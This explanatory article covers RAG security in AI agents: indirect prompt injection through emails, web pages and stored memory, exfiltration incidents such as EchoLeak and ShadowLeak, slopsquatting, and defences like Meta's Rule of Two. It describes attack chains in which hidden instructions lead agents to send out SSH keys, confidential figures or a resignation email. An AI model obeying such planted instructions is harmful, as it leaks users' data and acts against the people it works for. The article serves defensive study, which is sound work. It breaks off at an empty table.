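# Retrieval-augmented generation in AI agents: security risks, sandboxing, and the case for waiting

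## How retrieval works in an agent and where an attacker can enter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a program fetches text from outside a language model and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from a large body of text and then stops learning, so it lacks newer information such as last week's price list. A company also may not want a model trained on its private contracts. Retrieval addresses both problems because the documents stay in the company's own files, staff can correct them at any time, and the model answers from their current contents.

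The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who connected a text-generating model with 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written using retrieval and the other without it. They found the retrieval question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other more factual in 7.1%. Replacing the copy of Wikipedia also updated the system's knowledge.

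Agents now use retrieval too. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or code execution, over several steps. A bad document may therefore lead an agent to send a file to a stranger, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Many of the documents that an agent searches come from people outside the organisation that runs it.

### From a mailbox to an answer

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that searches the company's mail and documents, reads the five passages that best match a question, and can open links and send email. An employee asks it for the payment terms agreed with a supplier. Eight steps lead to the answer, and the first four happen long before the employee types anything.

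A program first copies mail from the mailboxes and files from the shared drives into a corpus, the body of material that the agent can search. This step matters for security because it determines who can write to the corpus. A folder of signed contracts might be open to only three people in the legal department, but anyone who knows a mailbox's address can add to it by sending an email.

The program then cuts each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, while the company in the example has 200,000 chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The program stores the embeddings in an index, which makes the corpus searchable.

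When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and ranks the chunks by how close they lie to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding $q$ and a chunk with embedding $d$, each a list of $n$ numbers,

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question has the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. A chunk of the supplier's contract has the embedding (2, 3, 6), whose length is 7. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives 2 + 6 + 12 = 20, so the similarity is 20 / (3 × 7), or about 0.95. A chunk about a different supplier's delivery dates, with the embedding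 (6, 2, 3), scores 16/21, or about 0.76. The canteen menu, with the embedding (2, 1, −2), scores 0.

The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring chunks, here the top five out of 200,000. To reach the model, an outsider's passage must therefore score higher than the fifth-best genuine chunk, which can be hard in a corpus full of relevant material. But the formula doesn't account for who wrote a chunk or whether it is true, and it scores a chunk containing instructions for the model the same way as a chunk of a contract.

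Next the program pastes the five chunks into the prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the employee's question and the company's standing instructions. Lewis and colleagues joined the retrieved text directly to the question. In a plain RAG system, the model's output is the answer. In an agent, it may instead be a tool call, a request to open a link or send a message, which the surrounding program carries out. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. Anthropic's post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents this way, as language models that use tools in a loop.

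### One stream of text

The security problem starts at the pasting step. To the employee, the question is a request and the five chunks are reference material. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and all it does is predict what comes next. Developers can put labels and markers around the chunks, but those are also tokens in the same sequence.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the form's contents as commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is available for current language models, because they have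 no internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or mark the retrieved text as data. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but on this account they don't rule it out, because the model itself still lacks the distinction. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever rule it out.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone other than the user or operator exploits this gap by placing instructions in content that the model will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it.

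In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) observed early on that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They built a test assistant that could search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes, much as commercial assistants do now. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the same email to them, so the text spread like a computer worm. They also steered Bing Chat, then a live Microsoft product, with invisible text on the page the user had open. Their attacks on a code-completion tool were less successful and lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The test assistant worked on prepared content and could not reach real systems, so these results showed only that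 such attacks were possible. The researchers did not measure how often the attacks would work when a user asked an ordinary question over a large corpus.

### Four forms of retrieval

The company assistant uses a private index built in advance from the company's own material. Agents also retrieve in three other ways, and the chance that an outsider's text reaches the model differs a lot between them.

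How exposed a private index is depends mostly on what the company puts in it. Outsiders have almost no way to write to an index of approved manuals. If the company adds mailboxes, support tickets and the CVs that candidates upload, outsiders can write to the index even though they cannot read it. A private index also gathers a great deal of confidential text in one place, which makes it worth stealing.

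In agentic search, the model runs successive searches and opens files itself instead of querying a prebuilt embedding index. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes the version common in programming, where the agent explores live files with commands such as grep, which finds lines containing a given string, and glob, which finds files by name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads certain instruction files at the start and searches for the rest as it works, which Anthropic says avoids stale indexes. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Grep generally gave more accurate answers, though scores also depended heavily on the software around the model.

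An agent that searches without an index can still retrieve planted text. Instead of making the text rank highly for similarity, an attacker can include the exact word that the agent is likely to search for, or put the text in a file with a promising name. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out that each further retrieval step gives the agent another chance to encounter planted text, whereas a plain RAG system makes a single pass. If each of 20 searches independently had a 5% chance of returning the text, the chance that at least one would return it would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

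With live web search, anyone with a website can add to the corpus. The organisation cannot review the pages beforehand, and Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could promote theirs with ordinary search-engine optimisation. A web tool that appears to be read-only can also send data out, because the address an agent requests can carry information to whoever runs the site.

The agent's own stored memory is the form of retrieval that people most easily overlook. Many agents write notes during one session and retrieve them in later ones, and an outsider can indirectly influence what those notes contain. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may summarise a manipulated web page into a memory entry and act on it much later, when the page is no longer in view. Checking either session alone would then reveal only half of the attack. Greshake and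 colleagues demonstrated a simple case in 2023, in which their assistant stored part of an injected instruction in its notes, behaved normally after a reset, and followed the instruction again when the user asked it to read the notes.

How easily an agent retrieves an attacker's stored instruction depends on the agent's design. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) compares systems that retrieve memories by embedding similarity, systems that use a separate model to pick the relevant ones, and systems that place every stored memory in the input every time. In the last group, the attacker's instruction is always included, whether or not it is relevant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that agents retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from. In its tests on two agents, about 50% of attack attempts achieved the attacker's goal on average, and attacks succeeded more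 often when an agent read and wrote its memory more readily.

### The supplier's message

In the company assistant example, the accounts department receives an email, apparently from a supplier, about a change of delivery dates. The email looks genuine and may even come from the supplier's real account, which somebody has broken into. It also contains an instruction, invisible to the human reader, for any AI system that processes the message to find certain confidential figures and send them to an outside address. The employee who receives the email notices nothing. Some weeks later, a colleague asks the assistant about the supplier's payment terms.

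Four conditions have to hold before the company suffers any harm:

1. The text gets into the corpus. Here the spam filter lets the message through and the indexing program picks it up.
2. The search returns it. The chunk with the hidden line has to be among the top five for a question that somebody really asks.
3. The model acts on it, and looks for the figures instead of treating the line as a curiosity in an email.
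4. The action has a harmful effect. The assistant has to be able to reach the figures, and the message carrying them has to leave the company.

Call these events *C*, *R*, *A* and *H*. The chance that the attack succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(C)\times P(R\mid C)\times P(A\mid C,R)\times P(H\mid C,R,A)$$

where the bar means "given that". With invented figures of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is 0.0225, a little over 2%. Halving any factor halves the total, and a defence that brought one factor to zero would make the other three irrelevant. The sum looks less comfortable once the attacker repeats the attempt, which costs almost nothing by email. A hundred independent messages at those odds would give a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice the messages would not be independent, since a filter that catches one will probably catch its near-copies, so 90% is on the high side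 for a lazy attacker. For an attacker who learns from each failure it may be too low.

Researchers have measured some of these factors. On the second, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that ordinary malicious text never came up in response to natural questions on 11 standard test corpora, while text they had tuned for retrieval came up almost every time. On the third, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that models differed widely in a public competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, compared with 1% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

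Numbers from separate studies can't simply be multiplied together, because each factor in the formula is conditional on the ones before it. The third has to be measured on the text that got through the second, and wording tuned for retrieval may make a model more or less likely to obey. A test of the whole chain is better evidence. In one by Chang and colleagues, a user asked a group of agents only for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email led the agents to send out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in over 80% of trials. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Since the email was already in the mailbox, that figure covers the last three factors together, for one older model in one set-up.

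The fourth factor depends less on the model than on what the company has connected to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the danger arises when untrusted text steers a system that can both retrieve confidential material and send requests anywhere. Receiving mail, searching documents and opening a public web page are each unremarkable, but the company assistant combines all three.

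A commercial product has met all four conditions at once. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. An outsider sent an email containing disguised instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its normal retrieval process pulled in the email, and Copilot's answer included an image link with internal data written into the address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything. Aim Security had a working version in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the two made the flaw public in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

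*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, which followed the same pattern in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a Gmail account. The researchers reported that it succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests. The outgoing request came from the research service rather than the user's computer, so the user's network monitoring could miss it.

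Both of those were researchers' demonstrations, but criminals are now trying something similar. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 7 October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. Finding such an email shows that someone attempted an attack, and establishes at most the first of the four conditions.

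Memory adds a stage to the chain. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of agents with persistent memory, traces an injected instruction from the agent's first exposure to it, through its retention in memory, to its adoption in a later decision. An agent that reads the instruction can still recover by not storing it. An agent can also appear to pass because it does nothing wrong when it reads the instruction, even though it has stored it as a rule for later use.

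Other attacks on retrieval need fewer conditions. To make the assistant give a false answer, an attacker has to get a false document into the corpus, the search has to return it, and the model has to rely on it, as it is designed to do. The document needs no hidden instruction, and the assistant needs no tools. Stealing from the store can require even less, because someone who can question the assistant may be able to extract confidential text without planting anything. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by the point where the attacker first acts. In 42 the attacker plants material before retrieval, and in 16 the attacker extracts private knowledge. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, which may not match what attackers do, but they show that a defence aimed only at hidden instructions does not stop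 many of the known attacks.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what an organisation should do, largely because they put different values on the four factors and on the usefulness of retrieval. Some would connect retrieval now and add layered safeguards, each of which reduces one or more of the factors. Others would allow it only in designs that contain it, where ordinary code rather than the model determines what actions a retrieved text can trigger. David C leans this way, asking for deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do. More cautious people would leave retrieval out until defences mature. David C also gives this view some support, conceding in the same post that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

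## The case for connecting retrieval now, with layered safeguards

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offer assistants that read outside content, and their security pages explain why the companies think people can use these assistants now. None of the three claims to have eliminated indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, because no single safeguard is sufficient. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers cannot solve the problem once and move on. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and expects that nobody will ever fully solve it.

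They argue that several safeguards together can make serious harm rare enough for the benefits to outweigh it, and that a company can then manage the remaining risk as it manages other risks. Google compares this risk to malware and phishing in its Workspace help pages. All three companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but retrieval also has security benefits, which are clearest when compared with the alternative.

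### Facts in a store and facts in weights

A company that wants a model to use its documents can connect them through retrieval or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

Suppose a purchasing manager at the company in the earlier example leaves for a competitor. In the same week, a supplier ends its contract, and a confidentiality clause requires the company to delete the supplier's price list.

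With retrieval, the IT department can cut off the manager's access by disabling the account, because a properly configured assistant searches only what the person asking may open. To withdraw the price list, the department deletes the file, and the indexing program removes its 12 chunks and their embeddings, so no search can return them. Copies may remain in backups, saved conversations and the agent's stored notes. The company has to clear those too, but an administrator can find and delete them all.

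With fine-tuning, disabling the manager's account also keeps her out, unless she took a copy of the model. The exposure was more serious while she still worked there. Everyone who uses a fine-tuned model uses the same weights, so she may have been able to extract passages from legal contracts that she had no right to open. The company could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but five restricted folders allow up to 2⁵ = 32 sets. It could also fine-tune only on documents that every employee may read, but that would leave out the contracts.

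The price list is even harder to remove. Training spreads a document's influence across many weights, so there is no single entry for an administrator to delete. The reliable fix is to go back to a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without the list. Training the model to refuse questions about the prices would take less work, but the information might remain in the weights, and a differently worded question might bring it out.

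Correcting a document is as simple as deleting one. Retrieval also lets the assistant link to the passages it used, so an employee can open the contract and check the answer. If someone has planted a false document, the link helps staff find it and see who added it. A link doesn't prove that the answer follows from the document, but a fine-tuned model has no comparable record of where a statement came from.

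All of this depends on correct permissions. Microsoft (2025) says administrators can use sensitivity labels to control which files its Copilot assistant draws on, and can stop it from summarising certain labelled files. But if a company has accidentally left its payroll folder open to all staff, an assistant that searches everything a person is allowed to open will make the payroll files much easier to find by chance.

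### What leaks from the store and from the model

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, measured leaks from both places. They studied leaks from weights using GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data is public and includes emails from the energy company Enron. They sent it 5,000 prompts designed to draw out personal details. In a separate test, they gave the model the openings of 1,000 training passages and counted how often it continued with something close to the original text.

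They then repeated both tests with retrieval from three collections of text outside the model's training data. As controls, they added random characters or a protective instruction to the prompts instead of retrieved text. The table shows what the model revealed from its training data.

| Text added to the prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Passages reproduced, out of 1,000 |
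|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 24 | 211 |
| Protective instruction | 252 | 7 | 24 | 203 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

Retrieval greatly reduced the leakage of email addresses and whole passages. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the retrieved text and less on what it memorised. Adding random characters to the prompt hardly changed the number of reproduced passages, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the result.

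But in the last row, with the other email collection connected, the model revealed only 17 phone numbers from its training data and another 65 from the retrieved emails. The total of 82 is about three times the 27 it revealed without retrieval.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked the store directly, in tests with Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5-turbo. Each prompt named a topic, so that the search would return related records, and asked the model to repeat them. When the store held Enron emails, 116 of 250 prompts made GPT-3.5-turbo copy at least 20 consecutive tokens from them. Another 250 prompts, written to extract personal details, yielded 205 such details.

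These are old models, and the study didn't compare putting the same documents in a model's weights with putting them in its retrieval store, which is the choice the company faces. It does show that keeping private text out of the weights doesn't protect it if anyone can query the store. Every prompt in the experiment could search the whole collection. Per-user permissions would limit each search to documents the employee could already open, so extracting one would gain them little. Permissions help less against indirect prompt injection, where the assistant follows the attacker's instructions with the user's permissions.

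Later research has proposed many further protections. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG for another survey titled *SoK* and found more proposed protections than mature ones.

### Invented software packages

Research on software packages shows that an inaccurate answer can create a security problem. A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register one of these invented names and upload malicious code under it, and the next programmer who follows the model's advice will install that code.

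Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from around 2024. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Retrieval can help here by putting the names and descriptions of real packages in the prompt. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports a modest gain for one open model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose rate fell from 16.14% without retrieval to 12.24% with it. Fine-tuning brought the rate as low as 2.66% for some models in the same paper. Fine-tuning therefore worked better on this measure, although a company would have to repeat it for each new model and as the registries change.

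Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models from 2026 and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the 2024 group. All five newer models invented the same 104 names, which would make good targets for an attacker. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found less repetition in a much smaller sample. Newer models in that sample used 403 different Python modules, 47 of them invented. The paper concluded that these models tend to make one-off mistakes, but a sample of that size could easily miss names that recur only occasionally.

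The most detailed recent test of retrieval comes from Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 4,000 programming tasks, split equally among Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They checked each name against a March 2026 registry snapshot and, unlike some earlier studies, counted each language's built-in modules as real. In the retrieval condition, the program gave the models information on five packages from the relevant registry.

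Djire and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest improvement of any method they tried. The average fell by 10.7 percentage points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust. But in JavaScript, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse, and the average rose by 12.7 points. One small Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect the cause was the npm index or the way their system searched it, and advise checking both before relying on them.

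The experiment also included prompts with made-up package names, and these raised the rate at which models invented packages by up to 45 points. Retrieval and having the model repeatedly review its own answer held up better than methods that only change how the model picks its next word. A model with real package data in front of it seems harder to mislead, although the experiment covered lists of recommendations, not finished programs.

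Retrieval should have a similar advantage for warnings about security flaws, since a programmer who asks which version of a package is safe needs a current answer. How well retrieval works for package names is only a partial guide here, because using a warning also requires matching it to the right version and judging whether the flaw matters. The source also needs checking, because anyone can publish to a public registry and a search may return an attacker's package. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, a simple check that the package exists will approve it.

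### How the layers fit together

Microsoft divides safeguards into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic safeguards but says they aren't available for everything. Reliably detecting every injected instruction, for example, remains an open research problem.

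In the earlier example, a supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to send confidential figures to an outside address. Microsoft's safeguards could interrupt that attack at several points:

- A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scans the retrieved email and may flag the hidden line.
- If the classifier misses it, the program can mark the email as outside text, for instance by putting a special character between the words. The system's instructions tell the model not to obey anything marked in this way.
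- If the model obeys anyway, permissions and sensitivity labels may keep the figures out of its reach.
- If it obtains the figures, the software can refuse to display images or links that would carry them to an outside server.
- If the model drafts an email containing them, an employee still has to read it and press send.

The first two safeguards are probabilistic, while the access rules and the blocking of images are deterministic. Microsoft compares this approach to the memory protections in operating systems, which stop many programming errors from becoming break-ins without removing the errors. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a similar set for its Gemini assistant, and says that Gemini will not display external images, which closes the route that EchoLeak used against Copilot.

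OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the reasoning with the example of a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Because some customers will lie to get one, the employer trains the worker to spot lies and also caps refunds to limit the loss when a lie succeeds. Similarly, if ChatGPT's agent is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, the software either shows the user what it would send and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

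The companies also keep testing and updating these layers. According to Gavish, Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them to retrain its defences. It can change fixed rules, such as which tools an agent may use in sequence, faster than it can retrain a model. Google also runs simulated attacks with each new defence switched on and off. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figures.

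OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model tries an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and improves the injection before its final attempt. In one demonstration, it placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used attacks like this one to train an updated agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

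Layers have costs of their own. Microsoft lists slower responses, false alarms that block legitimate work, and the expense of building and maintaining the system. Whether the whole arrangement is worthwhile then becomes a question of risk management, which is also how *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) treats attacks on retrieval. If an assistant is worth *B* a year, its safeguards cost *S*, and a successful attack would cost *L*, connecting it makes financial sense when the yearly chance of a successful attack, *p*, satisfies

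$$p < \frac{B-S}{L}$$

Suppose the assistant is worth £400,000 a year, the safeguards cost £100,000 and a successful attack would cost £5 million. The company gains on average if the yearly chance of a successful attack is below 6%. That threshold would be higher if refusing the assistant drove staff to unapproved tools with their own risks. The chance of a successful attack is hard to estimate. The posts from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI contain no estimate, and a figure for one customer might not apply to another with different data and connections.

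### The persistent attacker

The main objection is that safeguards which usually work will still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures were independent, only one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. In practice, an email that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next, especially if the developers trained both on similar examples. If the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, one attack in 40 gets through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025), and an attacker can easily send 40 emails.

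An attacker may not need to send any failed attempts to the target. If the product is sold commercially, they can open their own account, practise on it until an email works, and send the company only that email. The company then has no failed attempts to learn from.

OpenAI concedes that systems which screen incoming text usually don't catch fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that used an email written like an ordinary message about staff records. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails.

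The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams and phishing misleading. One difference is scale, since a trick that works on an agent may work for every customer who runs the same version, whereas a second employee may not fall for what fooled the first.

In reply, the companies say they don't have to stop every attempt. They aim to find new attacks before criminals do, block them quickly and make successful attacks more expensive. OpenAI argues that it has an advantage because it can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot. A central fix also reaches every customer at once, which partly answers the point about scale. This reply is plausible for attacks that criminals reuse against many targets, but weaker for a company whose secrets are valuable enough that someone would develop a new attack to use only once.

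For such a company, the deterministic limits matter more, because they work as well on the thousandth attempt as on the first. An assistant that cannot reach the confidential figures won't reveal them, however well the attacker writes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give an agent access only to the data it needs for the task. But each limit also reduces what the assistant can do. If a company confines outgoing mail to a fixed list of addresses, for example, the assistant can't write to a new supplier. If the company lifts that limit, it depends on an employee to read each draft carefully, even when there are 50 in a day.

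## The case for retrieval only inside designs that contain it

Supporters of containment assume that the model will sometimes obey an instruction planted by an outsider, so they focus on what the surrounding software lets the model do next. They welcome filters and better training as extras, but want a design that still protects the company when these fail.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, is one of the best-known supporters of this approach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre likewise tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He considers lists of forbidden phrases especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

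### The confused deputy

David C treats prompt injection as a version of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program with more privileges than they have into using its authority for them. For example, on a shared computer, a compiler, which turns code into working software, may be allowed to write to the billing file when ordinary users are not. If a user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, the compiler overwrites the bills. The operators can fix this by making the compiler check that the user has permission to write to a file before it writes there.

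The company assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It can read the supplier contracts because the employee can. The intruder in the supplier's email account can't read them, but can write an email that the assistant will read. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) makes a similar comparison to a low-privilege program that reaches protected files through a more privileged one. His team discovered EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier.

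The compiler's fix doesn't work for the assistant. The compiler knows which user made the request, but the assistant's request to open a contract comes from a model that has read the employee's question and five chunks by various authors, and nothing in the request shows whose words prompted it. The file server finds the employee's credentials valid and opens the contract. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. David C concludes that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable".

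He advises designers to assess an agent's tools by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. Here, the company would have to imagine the intruder using the assistant's search function and outgoing mail. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text keeps only the privileges of that person. Since retrieval mixes authors, a strict version of the rule would leave the assistant with the actions that all of them share:

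$$P_{\text{session}}=P_{\text{employee}}\cap P_1\cap P_2\cap P_3\cap P_4\cap P_5$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of actions available to whoever wrote chunk $i$. If the legal department wrote four chunks and the supplier wrote the fifth, the assistant can no longer do anything the supplier can't, including opening contracts and sending mail from the company's accounts. One retrieved email would stop it from consulting any more contracts, even though the company connected both sources so that it could use them together.

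David C wants developers to think about such limits early because of the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are now adding language models to most applications in the same way.

### Willison's rule and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's own rule is less strict. He advises against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Without access to private data, the agent has none for an attacker to steal. If it reads no untrusted content, an outsider can't give it instructions, and if it can't communicate with the outside, whatever it collects stays inside the company. Of the four conditions for a successful attack, removing untrusted content reduces *P*(*C*)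 to zero. Removing either of the others reduces the last factor to zero, at least when the attacker's aim is theft. These reductions don't depend on how often the model follows injected instructions.

Willison worries most about people who assemble agents themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to a model, lets a user add a mail tool from one firm and a web tool from another, and neither firm can protect the user from the risks of combining them. A single tool can pose the same risk. The MCP tool from GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code, could read public reports that anyone can file, access private code, and publish proposed changes.

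Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third item. "Changing state" includes paying an invoice or deleting a folder, which can cause damage even when no data leaves the company. Meta also permits an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or the developers have another reliable way to check them. It intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

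Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the customer's details, so it asks the customer to confirm every booking and doesn't visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant can send requests to any site, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins or private files. A coding agent can change the company's live systems, so software filters what it reads by author.

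Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong. Meta itself warns in its text that an agent that follows the rule may still give misinformation in its answers. Even with no means of sending data, the company assistant could repeat a false bank account number from a supplier's email, and an employee might then pay the attacker.

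### Applying the rules to the company assistant

The company assistant reads outside mail, searches confidential contracts, opens links and sends email, so it breaks both rules. The company could comply by removing any one of the three parts.

| Part removed | Change to the assistant | What employees lose | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It searches only approved internal documents | Answers about mail, support tickets and CVs | Suppliers' lawyers may have written parts of the contracts |
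| Private data | It searches only public pages and material that is not confidential | Answers about contracts and prices | The employee's question may itself be confidential |
| Way out | It opens no outside links or images, and a person approves each email | Replies that go out unattended | The person may approve a bad draft |

Meta suggests that an email agent could also comply by reading only mail from trusted senders. That wouldn't help here if the attacker is writing from the supplier's real account.

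For the question about payment terms, blocking the assistant from sending data outside the company sacrifices the least functionality, because the employee only needs an answer on the screen. If the search returns the malicious email and the model follows its instructions, the assistant may include the confidential figures in its answer, but only an employee who was already entitled to see them can read it.

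According to Meta, an agent may also change its configuration during a session, as long as the change breaks the path from untrusted text to harmful action. Ordinary code could enforce this with two flags, one set when the session takes in untrusted text and the other when it takes in private data. Once both are set, the program refuses any outward action that a person hasn't approved. The assistant could look up a supplier's new address on the web and then open the contract, but after that it couldn't use the web without approval. The order doesn't matter, because both texts remain in the model's input. More elaborate designs such as CaMeL and FIDES keep such records for individual pieces of data.

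### Attacks on real products

Willison argues that the dangerous combination is common, and lists 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025, including flaws in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave.

Since then, the security firm Radware has described two attacks on ChatGPT, in *ShadowLeak* (2025) and *ZombieAgent*. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* concerns Rovo, an assistant that works across Atlassian's workplace software. Another security firm, Miggo, disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant in January 2026. The latest comparable case is ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Copilot by the team, now at Cato Networks, that found EchoLeak. Simonovich (2026) published the findings in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026, and Infosecurity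 Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* summarises them.

| Case | Way in | Data exposed | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
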